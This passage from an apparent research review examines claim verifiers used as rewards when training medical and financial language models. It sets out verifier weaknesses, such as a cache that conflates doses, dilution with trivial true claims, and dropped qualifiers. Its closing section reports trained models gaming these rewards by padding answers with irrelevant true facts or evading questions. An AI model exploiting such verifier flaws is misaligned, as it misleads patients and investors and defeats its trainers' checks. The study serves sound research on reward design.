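GopherCite comes closest to an exception. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its first answers that raters found plausible and supported from 36.4% to 46.3% on questions that call for explanations. The reward came from a model trained on human ratings, though, and the TruthfulQA results are for a version without reinforcement learning. That version wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked the best, which is a milder use of the reward than training on it. The chosen answers were usually supported, but only 22.4% were truthful, compared with 31.0% for the original Gopher model, which answered without quotations and was less informative.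 The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the selection alone.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a policy against a verifier that searches Google. They describe reward hacking through loss of detail and drift away from the question, and report none involving weak sources. But their final evaluation used the standard version of VeriScore, which also searches Google with the claim as the query, so a popular falsehood that earned reward in training would probably have counted as correct in the evaluation too.

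## Which medical claims do the available sources fail to settle?

A medical verifier can avoid many popular falsehoods by searching guidelines, textbooks and research papers instead of the open web. But these sources don't settle many clinical claims, because good advice depends on the country, the year and the patient, and a claim often mentions none of them. The reward can therefore depend as much on the choice of source as on the quality of the answer.

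### The same answers checked against different sources

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, took 300 replies that verified doctors had written on Reddit and had a language model rewrite them in a friendlier style without changing the advice. They split the results into about 14 claims each and checked the claims in four ways:

| Basis for the verdict | Claims judged true |
|---|---|
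| Memory of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model | 95% |
| The doctor's original reply | 93% |
| Memory of GPT-4o | 70% |
| Passages from medical papers and textbooks | 63% |

The rewritten answers were faithful to what the doctors wrote, yet the literature supported fewer than two thirds of their claims. The verifier wrongly rejected claims mainly because the search found no relevant passage. The claims it wrongly accepted were mostly so general that many passages seemed to support them.

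Support in the literature also barely distinguished good answers from poor ones. The literature supported 61% of the claims in a second set of answers, written by members of the public on Yahoo! Answers, which Huang and colleagues describe as lower in quality. A reward that scores the two sets almost equally gives a policy little incentive to write like a doctor, although the comparison is loose because the sets answer different questions.

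A follow-up looked at known errors. For Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, clinicians re-examined 225 sentences from chatbot answers about mental health and pregnancy and confirmed factual errors in 86. GPT-5.4 then judged the claims in those sentences against evidence from different sources:

| Knowledge source | Wrong sentences that the evidence contradicted |
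|---|---|
| 30.3 million passages from papers and textbooks | 22 of 86 |
| Google | 15 of 86 |
| Google Scholar | 13 of 86 |
| Google and Google Scholar together | 13 of 86 |

Searching the web didn't solve the problem. The medical collection's lead was statistically significant across the four sources, although no single pair of sources differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. A clinician had marked as wrong the claim that dizziness on standing is "also known as orthostatic hypotension", because that term is a specific diagnosis of a measured drop in blood pressure. The medical collection contained that definition, and the judge refuted the claim. Google returned a page from UCLA Health, a respected hospital system, that put the term in brackets after "Feeling dizzy when standing up", and the judge accepted the claim.

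Even with the best source, a contradiction-based reward would have accepted 64 of the 86 wrong sentences. A support-based reward would have accepted 38, but it would also have rejected about 54 of the 139 correct sentences, compared with about 17 for the contradiction-based one. (The 54 and 17 are calculated from the published precision and recall.) Youden's index *J* is only 0.17 for the support-based reward and 0.13 for the contradiction-based one. Both rewards would probably do better on ordinary sentences, since clinicians had initially marked all 225 sentences in this set as wrong. The clinicians who made the final decisions had also seen six verifiers' verdicts, which may have influenced them.

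Part of the trouble is coverage. Huang, Dai and colleagues ran the same verifier on older sets of health claims for which the relevant articles are known, and counted how many of those articles their collection contained:

| Set of claims | Relevant articles in the collection | False claims that the evidence contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90% | 81% |
| SciFact-Open | 81% | 79% |
| HealthVer | 42% | 38% |
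| CovidFact | 14% | 34% |
| Chatbot answers | Unknown | 26% |

The SciFact claims come from research abstracts, which makes them easier to check. A verifier that does well on them may still miss most of the errors in a chatbot's answer.

### Guidelines that disagree or have expired

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared the US and international editions of 82 articles in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. They chose topics on which regional advice differs and found 731 differences that matter for treatment, for example in first-line drugs, dosing limits or diagnostic thresholds. A claim can therefore be correct in the US but wrong in another country. If the claim doesn't name a country, a verifier may check it against the wrong country's guideline and reward advice that the patient's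 own doctors would reject.

Some countries also have much more written guidance than others. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) gathered 32,155 recommendations, including many from the United States, Britain and Germany that are spread across specialties, but relatively few from Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, which cover a narrower range. A support-based reward would probably push the model being trained towards the advice of the countries that publish most.

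Guidelines also change. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 721 differences in advice between successive versions of guidelines. For example, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity revised its advice as new drugs appeared, so a treatment that fitted its 2018 guideline may not fit the 2024 one. When asked about the current advice, GPT-5 chose it 71% of the time and the replaced version 15% of the time.

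Models did steadily worse on more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at their training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines are more widely cited and so appear more often in training data. A search engine could have the same bias, since many pages may still repeat advice that the original publisher has withdrawn. The collection that Huang, Dai and colleagues searched doesn't record when a passage was published, so a judge can't tell which of two conflicting guidelines is newer.

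Web search helps only a little with both problems. In tests by Bergamaschi and colleagues, it raised Gemini models' adherence to newly updated advice by 4.6 percentage points and to international advice by 4.2. Giving the models the right guideline directly worked much better. The search tools that Guan and colleagues tried changed accuracy by between −3% and +14%.

### Papers that a verifier can't read or shouldn't trust

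Many medical papers are behind paywalls, so a verifier can often read only the abstract. Suppose an abstract reports that a drug reduced heart attacks by a fifth, while a table in the full paper shows that only patients under 65 benefited. A judge that reads the abstract may accept a claim that the drug protects 80-year-olds. It would also find no support for a true claim about a side effect that appears only in the table. Tests such as SciFact can't reveal this gap, because their claims come from abstracts.

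Other papers are easy to find but have been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted, depending on the model. A verifier can look up retraction notices, but a judge given only a passage from a retracted paper will rarely detect the retraction and discount the passage.

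Like pages that copy one another, medical papers can repeat the same evidence, because a single trial often produces several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate evidence. When asked directly about two papers on erenumab, a migraine drug, GPT-5.5 identified every time which one came from an independent trial. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the original trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts. It did the same on two other topics.

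### Advice for some patients and practice that nobody wrote down

A passage can report a sound result that doesn't apply to the patients in the claim. Krishna and colleagues give the example of olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer. A trial found that it delayed the disease in patients who had relapsed, but the claim was about patients who had just finished their first treatment. A judge could read the trial correctly and still wrongly apply its result to the second group.

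Mismatches like this are common in search results. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 200 passages from the best search tool that Huang, Dai and colleagues tested. Only 27% concerned exactly the condition and patients in the claim, and 56% were too broad or too narrow. Doses can be hard to match too. A judge checking whether adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours may have only a passage that gives 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight, so it has to assume a weight. The claim fits the range for a 60-kilogram adult (300–600 mg) but exceeds the range for a 35-kilogram adult (175–350 mg).

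A claim can also lose its condition before the search begins. One reply in *MedScore* advised that a doctor may recommend a specialist if certain tests are uncommon. FActScore's method of splitting answers into claims dropped the condition, producing "They may recommend that you see a specialist". In a sample of three answers, 23% of the claims from that method had lost a condition or qualifier, compared with 10% for MedScore's own method.

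Some sound medical advice isn't documented on any page. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects the outcomes of treatment, notes that guidelines set general standards and don't describe the best treatment for an individual. They rarely suggest alternatives for patients who don't take their medicine, and they don't deal with prescribing cascades, in which a doctor prescribes one drug to treat the side effects of another. Doctors resolve such cases partly from experience. A verifier treats undocumented advice the same way whether it is sound or invented.

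### How Baichuan-M3 checks its claims

*Baichuan-M3* describes in unusual detail a medical model trained with a claim verifier. An earlier model from the same team was trained mainly with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. Once that model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details that could earn the last few points, which increased the risk of false claims. The team therefore added a second reward, for accuracy.

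The first step is to extract claims. GPT-5 did this well but too slowly for training, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The small model finds 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 finds, compared with 30.5% for a model of its size without that training. The policy isn't penalized for false claims that the extractor misses, so it could learn to use wording that tends to escape extraction, although the team doesn't report that this happened.

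A search agent then looks for evidence in authoritative sources such as clinical guidelines. It can search repeatedly and decides when it has enough evidence to label the claim "supported", "refuted" or "uncertain".

One training step can produce thousands of claims, and searching for each would take too long. But different answers to the same question make many of the same claims in different words, so the system stores its verdicts in a two-level cache. The first level reuses a verdict when a new claim is identical to an old one. The second turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and reuses the verdict of an old claim whose embedding is close enough. As the cache filled, the share of claims it covered rose from under 40% to about 80%, and the number of outside searches fell by about 85%.

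The team admits that the cache may treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. Suppose the correct starting dose of ardovan, an invented heart drug, is 5 mg a day. One answer gives this dose, the agent confirms it, and the cache stores "supported". If another answer gives 7.5 mg, the cache may return "supported" without a search because the two sentences differ by only one number.

Both answers then get the same accuracy reward, and training no longer favours the correct dose. If the rubric also rewards answers that name a dose, a policy that hasn't learned the dose gains by guessing. This error would be exploitable because it could work for any drug whose correct dose is in the cache, and a stored verdict is more dependable than a judge's occasional mistake. If the verifier checks the wrong dose first, the correct dose may also get the cached "refuted" verdict.

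The team says a later step that reweights claims deals with this problem. But that step also groups claims by similarity and never repeats a search, so it's hard to see how it would distinguish 5 mg from 7.5 mg. The team doesn't report that the policy learned to exploit the cache. The final evaluation ran a new search for every claim, which should have exposed many of the wrong doses if they had become common.

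Small numerical errors can get past a verifier even without a cache. For *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that a verifier had accepted and found five wrong, though none was fabricated. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, one excluded 130 from a blood-pressure target that includes it, one presented a weaker recommendation as the strongest kind, and one was too broad about which patients may exercise. The sample deliberately included more claims on which two judges disagreed, so the estimated error rate for all accepted claims is lower, at 3.2%.

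### Diluting errors and playing safe

The simplest way to use the verdicts is to subtract a penalty from the task score, which here comes from the rubric:

reward = task score − α × (penalised claims ÷ all claims)

where α sets the size of the penalty. The Baichuan team names two ways to exploit this formula. In *dilution*, the policy adds true but trivial claims. In *excessive caution*, it leaves out useful information to avoid being wrong. The table shows both, with α set to 1:

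| Answer | Penalised / all claims | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 / 10 | 0.20 |
| Ten trivial true claims added | 2 / 20 | 0.10 |
| Cut to three safe claims | 0 / 3 | 0 |

Diluting the errors with correct claims halves the penalty, even though the patient still reads both errors. The short answer has no errors, but it may leave out what the patient needed to know.

To prevent dilution, *Baichuan-M3* first merges claims that mean nearly the same thing. It then gives each remaining claim *c* a weight *w*(*c*) and calculates

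accuracy reward = −(sum of *w*(*c*) over refuted and uncertain claims) ÷ (sum of *w*(*c*) over all claims + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The team intends this to make errors in the main diagnosis cost more than errors in marginal remarks.

The formula stops repetition but not varied filler. Suppose every claim in the original answer has a weight of 0.9, and the penalty is 1.8 ÷ 9, or 0.20. If the policy adds ten rewordings of one trivial fact, they merge into a single claim and the penalty falls only to 0.18. But if it adds ten different trivial facts, each in its own sentence, every new claim closely resembles its sentence and also gets a weight of about 0.9, so the penalty falls to 0.10, exactly as before. The weight measures how closely a claim matches the answer's wording, which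 is a poor guide to how much the claim matters to the patient.

Against excessive caution, the team reduces the penalty for answers with low task scores, so that the policy can first learn to give useful answers:

reward = task score + λ × accuracy reward

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−10 × (task score − 0.85) ÷ 0.20))

This multiplier is close to 0 for task scores below 0.75 and close to 1 above 0.95. It has an odd side effect for answers with many errors. Here is the reward when a fifth of the weighted claims are refuted or uncertain:

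| Task score | λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Only when the accuracy penalty exceeds 0.08 does an answer that scores 0.80 on the task receive a higher reward than an equally inaccurate one that scores 0.90. A policy that can't correct its errors could therefore gain by being slightly less helpful. This wouldn't affect answers with few errors, because their penalty is too small.

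The team compared three rewards, starting from the same partly trained model. Scores are from HealthBench, a test that grades medical answers against rubrics:

| Reward | HealthBench score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task score only | About 0.68 | Rose to 0.08 |
| Fixed penalty | Fell sharply | Fell about as far as with the weighted penalty |
| Weighted penalty with λ | About 0.665 | Fell to about 0.035 |

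The last design kept most of the usefulness that the fixed penalty destroyed. But the team introduced the weights and the multiplier together, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weights reduced dilution.

In the full-size model, accuracy training cut refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 65.1. These rates come from a slower, more thorough version of the same verifier, and the team doesn't compare its verdicts with clinicians'. Uncertain claims may have fallen partly because the model moved to better-documented subjects.

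The team also tested the model's medical knowledge. After accuracy training, 44.9% of its remaining false claims matched errors in that knowledge, a larger share than before. The team concludes that training mostly stopped the model from contradicting its existing knowledge and taught it little new medicine. This is consistent with a reward that can penalise a wrong dose but never supplies the correct one.

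### Rewarding citations that exist

A simpler check is whether the papers an answer cites are real. In a Stanford course project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO to cite real papers from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, and the reward was

(real references − 2 × invented references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

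An answer with no references received −1. Training lowered the share of invented references from 85.5% to 76.7%, and results improved on 30 of the 40 test questions.

The reward checks only that a cited paper exists, so an irrelevant paper can earn full credit, as would a retracted one that is still in the databases. The trained model relied more on famous sources, and its answers mentioned the *New England Journal of Medicine* 89 times, up from 68 before training. This helped on some questions. But when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, a niche subject, the original model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

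The policy could also have earned a higher reward by citing nothing, since its average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. It never used this loophole, and the number of references per answer rose only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7. The policy may rarely have written an answer without references, so training would have had almost no such answers to reinforce.

Goyal checked for other kinds of reward hacking, such as reusing the same references across questions, and found none. But the project was small, with one training run per setting and 40 test questions with four answers each. Its main result comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same questions. With further training, the share of invented references rose again to 79.7%. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and without this training invented 68.5%, a smaller share than the trained small model.

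## Which financial claims do the available sources fail to settle?

A financial claim can contain the right figure and still be wrong about whose figure it is, what it measures, which period it covers or what unit it is in. A judge that finds the same digits in a document may accept the claim anyway. This can happen even with the accounts of listed companies, which look easier to check than medical advice because the companies have to publish their figures on a schedule and auditors review the annual ones.

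In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 540 questions about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They checked whether each number matched its source and, separately, whether it meant what the answer said. The digits or arithmetic were right for 95% to 99% of the claims. Among the claims that failed at least one check, 68% to 82% had the right digits or arithmetic but the wrong meaning. Such errors made up 5% of all claims for GPT-6 Astra and 15% for DeepSeek.

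| Wrong label | Claim | What the filings show |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Point72 group held 256 Take-Two shares. | One firm in the group held 256. The group held 2,854,645. |
| Measure | Exxon Mobil's current debt was $4,892 million. | That is only the long-term debt due within a year. Current debt was $4,955 million. |
| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt was $7,832 million at the end of fiscal 2026. | That figure comes from a first-quarter report. The year-end figure was $9,227 million. |
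| Unit | A column of executives' deferred pay at JPMorgan shows $0.54 million. | The column shows $542, in dollars and not thousands. |

Sometimes the document doesn't print the unit label. Large US investment managers list their holdings on Form 13F, where they reported values in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since. A judge has to know the filing date and when the unit changed to read the number correctly.

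Fiscal years cause a similar problem. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's comparison of Walmart's fiscal 2025 with Tesla's fiscal 2024 as an error. But Walmart's fiscal 2025 ended in January 2025, so the two periods overlap by eleven months. Comparing fiscal years with the same label would have meant comparing periods nearly a year apart.

Companies also restate old figures, so an early filing and a later one can give different revenue for the same year. They publish their own measures, such as "adjusted" profit, which leaves out costs that management considers unusual. Many ratios appear in no document. An agent in the FinVerify study divided the revenue of Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment by total company revenue and got 19.1%. The expected method was to divide by the revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. Both divisions are correct, so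 checking the arithmetic can't settle which one answers the question.

### A growth rate with two right answers

Tarn Optics, a fictional lens maker, sold $200 million of lenses at home last year and 3 billion crowns' worth abroad. This year both figures rose by 12%, but the crown fell from $0.100 to $0.094.

| | Last year | This year, as reported | This year, at last year's exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
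| Home sales | $200m | $224m | $224m |
| Foreign sales | $300m | $316m | $336m |
| Total | $500m | $540m | $560m |
| Growth | – | 8% | 12% |

Tarn's filing gives both growth rates and calls the second one growth "at constant currency". The policy writes "Tarn's revenue grew 12%". Most readers would take this to mean reported revenue, which grew 8%. The verdict depends on which passage the judge sees:

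| Passage | Likely verdict on "revenue grew 12%" |
|---|---|
| "Tarn grows revenue 12% at constant currency" | Supported, unless the judge insists on the qualifier |
| A table with revenue of $540m and $500m | Contradicted if the judge does the division, otherwise inconclusive |
| "Revenue rose 8%, or 12% at constant currency" | Either, depending on how strict the judge is |

The search uses the words of the claim "revenue grew 12%", so it favours passages that contain "12%". If the judge accepts the claim, it gets the same reward as the two accurate versions, "revenue grew 8%" and "revenue grew 12% at constant currency". The reward then doesn't train the policy to add "at constant currency". If the policy already tends to omit that phrase, perhaps because headlines do, the reward won't correct this.

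### What the sources leave out

Some claims depend on data that a verifier can't search for free. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, use the example of whether Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese distiller, met expectations for earnings per share. The company's report contains the earnings but not the expectations. Data firms collect analysts' forecasts and sell them under licence, and two firms may calculate different averages. A verifier on the open web has to rely on news stories that mention one of these averages.

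News stories also tend to repeat press releases. If Tarn's release leads with 12%, ten news sites may do the same, and the reported 8% may appear only in the filing.

Prices go out of date faster than most facts. A verifier that stores its evidence before training, like Binary RAR's, will keep accepting last month's share price and may reject today's. FinVerify checks that a cited document was already public on the date in question. This catches documents published later, but an old document passes even if a newer one has replaced it.

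Even fresh evidence can be wrong. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick stocks from daily news summaries and checked its reasoning against the same summaries. One published summary describes a Nasdaq fund's rise from a morning low of $572.48 to $578.40 at the end of the morning as a 2.8% rebound, but the rise is actually 1.0%. Repeating "2.8%" would be faithful to the evidence, so a policy that calculated the correct figure might lose reward.

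The available sources cover small and foreign companies least. Most of the verifiers described below rely on the filings of large American companies, which label their numbers in a machine-readable format called XBRL. An XBRL tag gives a number's accounting concept, period and unit, so software doesn't have to infer them from the layout of a table. Even so, *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) dropped seven of its initial 50 S&P 500 companies because they used non-standard tags or lacked key items. Zhu and colleagues warn that a company may have disclosed a value even if the tag is missing. A verifier built for these filings has even less usable data when a company publishes only a scanned report in Thai.

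### Checking what a number means

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a verifier that sorts financial claims into six types and checks different types differently. The types are numerical, temporal, comparative, regulatory, computational, and claims about an entity's attributes, such as who its finance chief is. For a numerical claim, the verifier extracts the value, unit, period and entity and looks for a table cell that matches all four. For a computational claim, it picks a formula from 47 templates, takes the inputs from the tables and redoes the calculation, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding.

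A general text judge usually skips that last step. On 200 calculated claims, FActScore's method caught 57% of the errors and FinGround caught all of them. On a broader test, FinGround scored 90.2% F1 (which combines precision and recall) on calculations and 87.2% on matching claims to evidence. Matching is the weaker step for a claim like Tarn's. If FinGround matches the claim to the two revenue totals, it will calculate 8% and flag the 12%, but if it matches the claim to the line about constant currency, it may find the 12% there and accept the claim.

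FinGround has a separate verdict, "unverifiable", for claims on which it finds no evidence, though a designer who used it as a reward would still have to decide what that verdict earns. Its errors also follow patterns that a policy could learn:

- When a false value was within 5% of the true one, FinGround caught only 71.4% of the errors, in a test of 50 claims.
- About half of the true claims that it wrongly flagged contained hedged language, so a policy could gain by dropping words like "approximately".
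- Another 31% of the wrongly flagged claims involved restated figures, where the old and new values both appear in the evidence.

VeriFin, which Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, describe, leaves the final decision to software. Suppose someone asks for Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes a plan, which here is to add research costs to selling and administrative costs.
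2. Software looks up the two values in Apple's XBRL data, $34,550 million and $27,601 million.
3. VeriFin confirms the formula from a source other than the answer, such as the calculation rules that Apple filed with its accounts.
4. A solver called Z3 tests whether the answer agrees with the total, $62,151 million, to within half a unit of the last reported digit.

VeriFin abstains when it can't establish a value or a formula. It would probably reject Tarn's unqualified "12%", since the tagged revenues give 8%. But it would probably abstain on the accurate constant-currency claim, because the $560 million behind it is the company's own figure and has no standard tag.

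FinVerify adds further checks to this approach. Guan and colleagues examined 190 wrong answers from financial agents and found that 76% had missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and 17% used a wrong definition, method or interpretation. Only two answers failed on arithmetic or signs. A language model sorted the errors, and nobody checked its labels. FinVerify therefore tests dates, sources, comparability, accounting and definitions separately, and accepts a claim only if it passes every test that applies. A language model extracts the numbers and must quote the evidence word for word, and software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence.

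The next table compares both systems with a general language-model judge on the same answers. The rates are calculated from the published counts, with each abstention treated as a withheld reward.

| Answers | Verifier | False answers accepted | True answers not accepted | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals from company filings, by Qwen3-30B | General judge | 38% | 55% | 0.08 |
| | VeriFin | 0% | 17% | 0.83 |
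| Longer analyses, by five models | General judge | 63% | 7% | 0.30 |
| | FinVerify | 11% | 59% | 0.30 |

VeriFin's result is impressive, but its test questions came from the same kind of filed calculation rules that it uses to check answers. On a test that mixes tables and text, it still accepted no wrong answers but abstained on 20% to 38% of the questions.

On the longer analyses, FinVerify and the general judge have almost the same *J*, but the judge accepted 120 of the 190 wrong answers and FinVerify only 21, so a policy trained against the judge would have far more errors to exploit. The comparison is somewhat unfair because FinVerify could read filing tables that the judge couldn't. When the evidence was only a passage and a table, FinVerify's advantage mostly disappeared. On one such test, 89.0% of the answers it accepted were correct, against 85.2% for the judge. On another, the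 judge's percentage was slightly higher.

All three systems still depend on a language model to interpret text. In VeriFin and FinVerify, a model identifies which measure, period and unit the question is about. VeriFin rejected one correct answer about fiscal 2025 because it had looked up fiscal 2026, and it made another error by confusing the net value of a company's property with the gross value. So far, such misreadings have caused false rejects. They could cause false accepts if the policy misread the question in the same way, because the solver would then confirm an answer that is correct only for the misread question. Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often their model assigns a wrong period or unit.

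### When a verifier flags everything

Panda's FinVerBench tests whether language models can tell when a company's financial statements are inconsistent. It takes real statements from 43 companies and changes one number in some of them so that, for example, net income differs between two pages. The main comparison used 43 unaltered sets of statements and 62 altered ones. Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the unaltered sets as wrong.

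The models' arithmetic was mostly right. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged the statement because it gave total current assets as $35.0 billion. The totals differed because the simplified statement left out other assets, such as prepaid expenses. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake by giving a checklist of simple sums. Seven of the models flagged everything. A verifier that does this would teach the policy nothing if used as a reward, because every answer would score the same.

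A program that used fixed rules to test 15 accounting relationships raised no false alarms but found only 52.8% of the altered statements. With 30 relationships, it found every altered statement but also flagged every unaltered one.

The benchmark's design also affected the scores. At first, Claude Sonnet 4 found every altered statement and raised no false alarms. But some of the altered numbers had decimals, such as $534.66 million in a table of whole millions, which revealed the change. After Panda rounded them, the model found 79% of the altered statements. Panda also found 119 altered statements whose changed line the model couldn't see, and relabelled them "not enough information". Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues fixed bugs in their scoring software, the share of Claude's numbers that it marked as having the right meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers hadn't changed.

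### Has anyone trained a model on such a verifier?

At least two published training runs have rewarded a model for financial text that a language-model judge found consistent with retrieved evidence. Neither used FinGround, VeriFin or FinVerify, and neither is reported to have taught the model to get false financial claims accepted. That risk is inferred from verifiers' errors, and nobody has yet observed it in a trained financial model. Other financial rewards, such as Fin-o1's, use rules to score the accuracy, format and logic of an answer, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

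Yin and colleagues at Ant Group split each answer into facts with four parts: entity, measure, value and time. Qwen3-32B checked each fact against the documents given to Qwen3-8B, the model being trained. The reward fell with each error, up to a cap, and a second reward went to answers with at least as many facts as the starting model's. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 86.5 to 89.5 out of 100 on one dataset and from 90.2 to 93.3 on another. Without the second reward, answers shrank from 13.4 facts to 12.0 on the first dataset but grew slightly on the other.

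The remaining errors are the kind to expect from Tarn's example. In 55% of them, the answer left out the time, although the documents gave it. Another 28% had the wrong time, including mistakes in converting fiscal years to calendar years, and 17% were numerical, mostly poor rounding. Yin and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for errors before training, so it's unclear whether the policy learned to leave out the time or had always done so.

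Sun and colleagues combined a judge's score with the profit from the stocks that the model picked. The judge saw relevant passages from the news summaries and scored how well the evidence, the reasoning and the decision agreed. The average of the three, *s*, ran from 0 to 1. They trained on Chinese stocks and tested on Chinese and American ones:

| Reward, where *r* is the return | Hallucination rate, Chinese stocks | Hallucination rate, American stocks |
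|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| *r* | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| *r* + 2*s* | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| *r* × (0.5 + *s*) for gains, *r* × (2 − *s*) for losses | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Both rewards that included the judge nearly eliminated hallucinations on the market used for training, but on American stocks the model hallucinated slightly more often than before training.

The formula in the last row prevents the policy from reducing the penalty for a losing pick by giving poorly supported reasoning. If the reward were *r* × *s*, a 10% loss would carry a penalty of 0.09 at *s* = 0.9 but only 0.05 at *s* = 0.5. When Sun and colleagues tried that reward, *s* averaged 0.711 on profitable picks and 0.578 on losing ones, which they interpret as the policy evading the penalty. But the policy didn't know the return when it wrote its reasoning, so poor reasoning may instead have led to worse picks. Sun and colleagues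 stopped training at a preset step and say that a longer run might teach the model to get around the verifier.

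## What have models learned to write when such a verifier rewards them?

Models trained against claim verifiers have mostly learned to write true statements that are less useful to the reader, an effect that several runs measured. In other runs, models evaded questions by answering very briefly or refusing when that earned more reward. None of the runs below shows a model learning to get false claims past a verifier that searches for evidence, but few of them could have detected it. Models trained against other kinds of language-model judge have learned to earn full marks with outputs that contain no answer.

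### True statements that don't answer the question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most accurate of its own answers to about 3,000 questions, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more questions. Llama-3.3-70B extracted the claims and judged them against Google results.

When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model answered that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for precision and detail, although it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

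The core of their reward, supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1), lets a model raise its score by adding true generalities. An answer with 7 supported claims out of 10 scores 7/11, or 0.64. Adding ten true generalities raises that to 17/21, or 0.81, though the three unsupported claims remain. Correcting two of those three instead would have raised the score about as much, to 9/11, or 0.82.

The incentive is strongest when the policy knows little about the subject:

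| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0/1 = 0 |
| Ten guesses, three of them right | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| "I don't know", then 13 true facts about something related | 13/14 = 0.93 |

Amatya and colleagues retrained the same model with this method and quote several answers like the one in the last row. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93. For a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple (0.84), and for Alexandre Hohagen, it explained where the two names come from (0.75).

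To prevent such answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added two terms:

reward = supported ÷ (all + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported) + μ × preferred

The second term rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant: "preferred" is 1 if a language model finds the answer better than a reference model's and 0 otherwise. The next table shows the results of training with different weights, averaged over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

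| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

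Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o then preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers even less often. The researchers read the answers and found that correct but less relevant general statements had inflated both scores.

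They also warn that rewarding precision alone teaches a model to write short answers with little detail. That didn't happen in this comparison, where the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The formula's slight preference for longer answers may have helped prevent it.

The relevance term restored the win rate but lowered precision by 1.6 points. It adds a bonus of at most 0.1 to the score, so it can't deter all padding. In the example above, the ten generalities add 0.17, which is more than the answer could lose. An average answer from the model trained with this term has 29 supported claims out of about 40. Ten generalities would add only about 0.06 to its score, which is less than it would lose with the bonus. Padding therefore raises the score most in answers that are short or inaccurate, which are likely to be the ones on subjects the model knows least about. When the researchers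 raised the weight on detail to 0.1, padding became a problem again.

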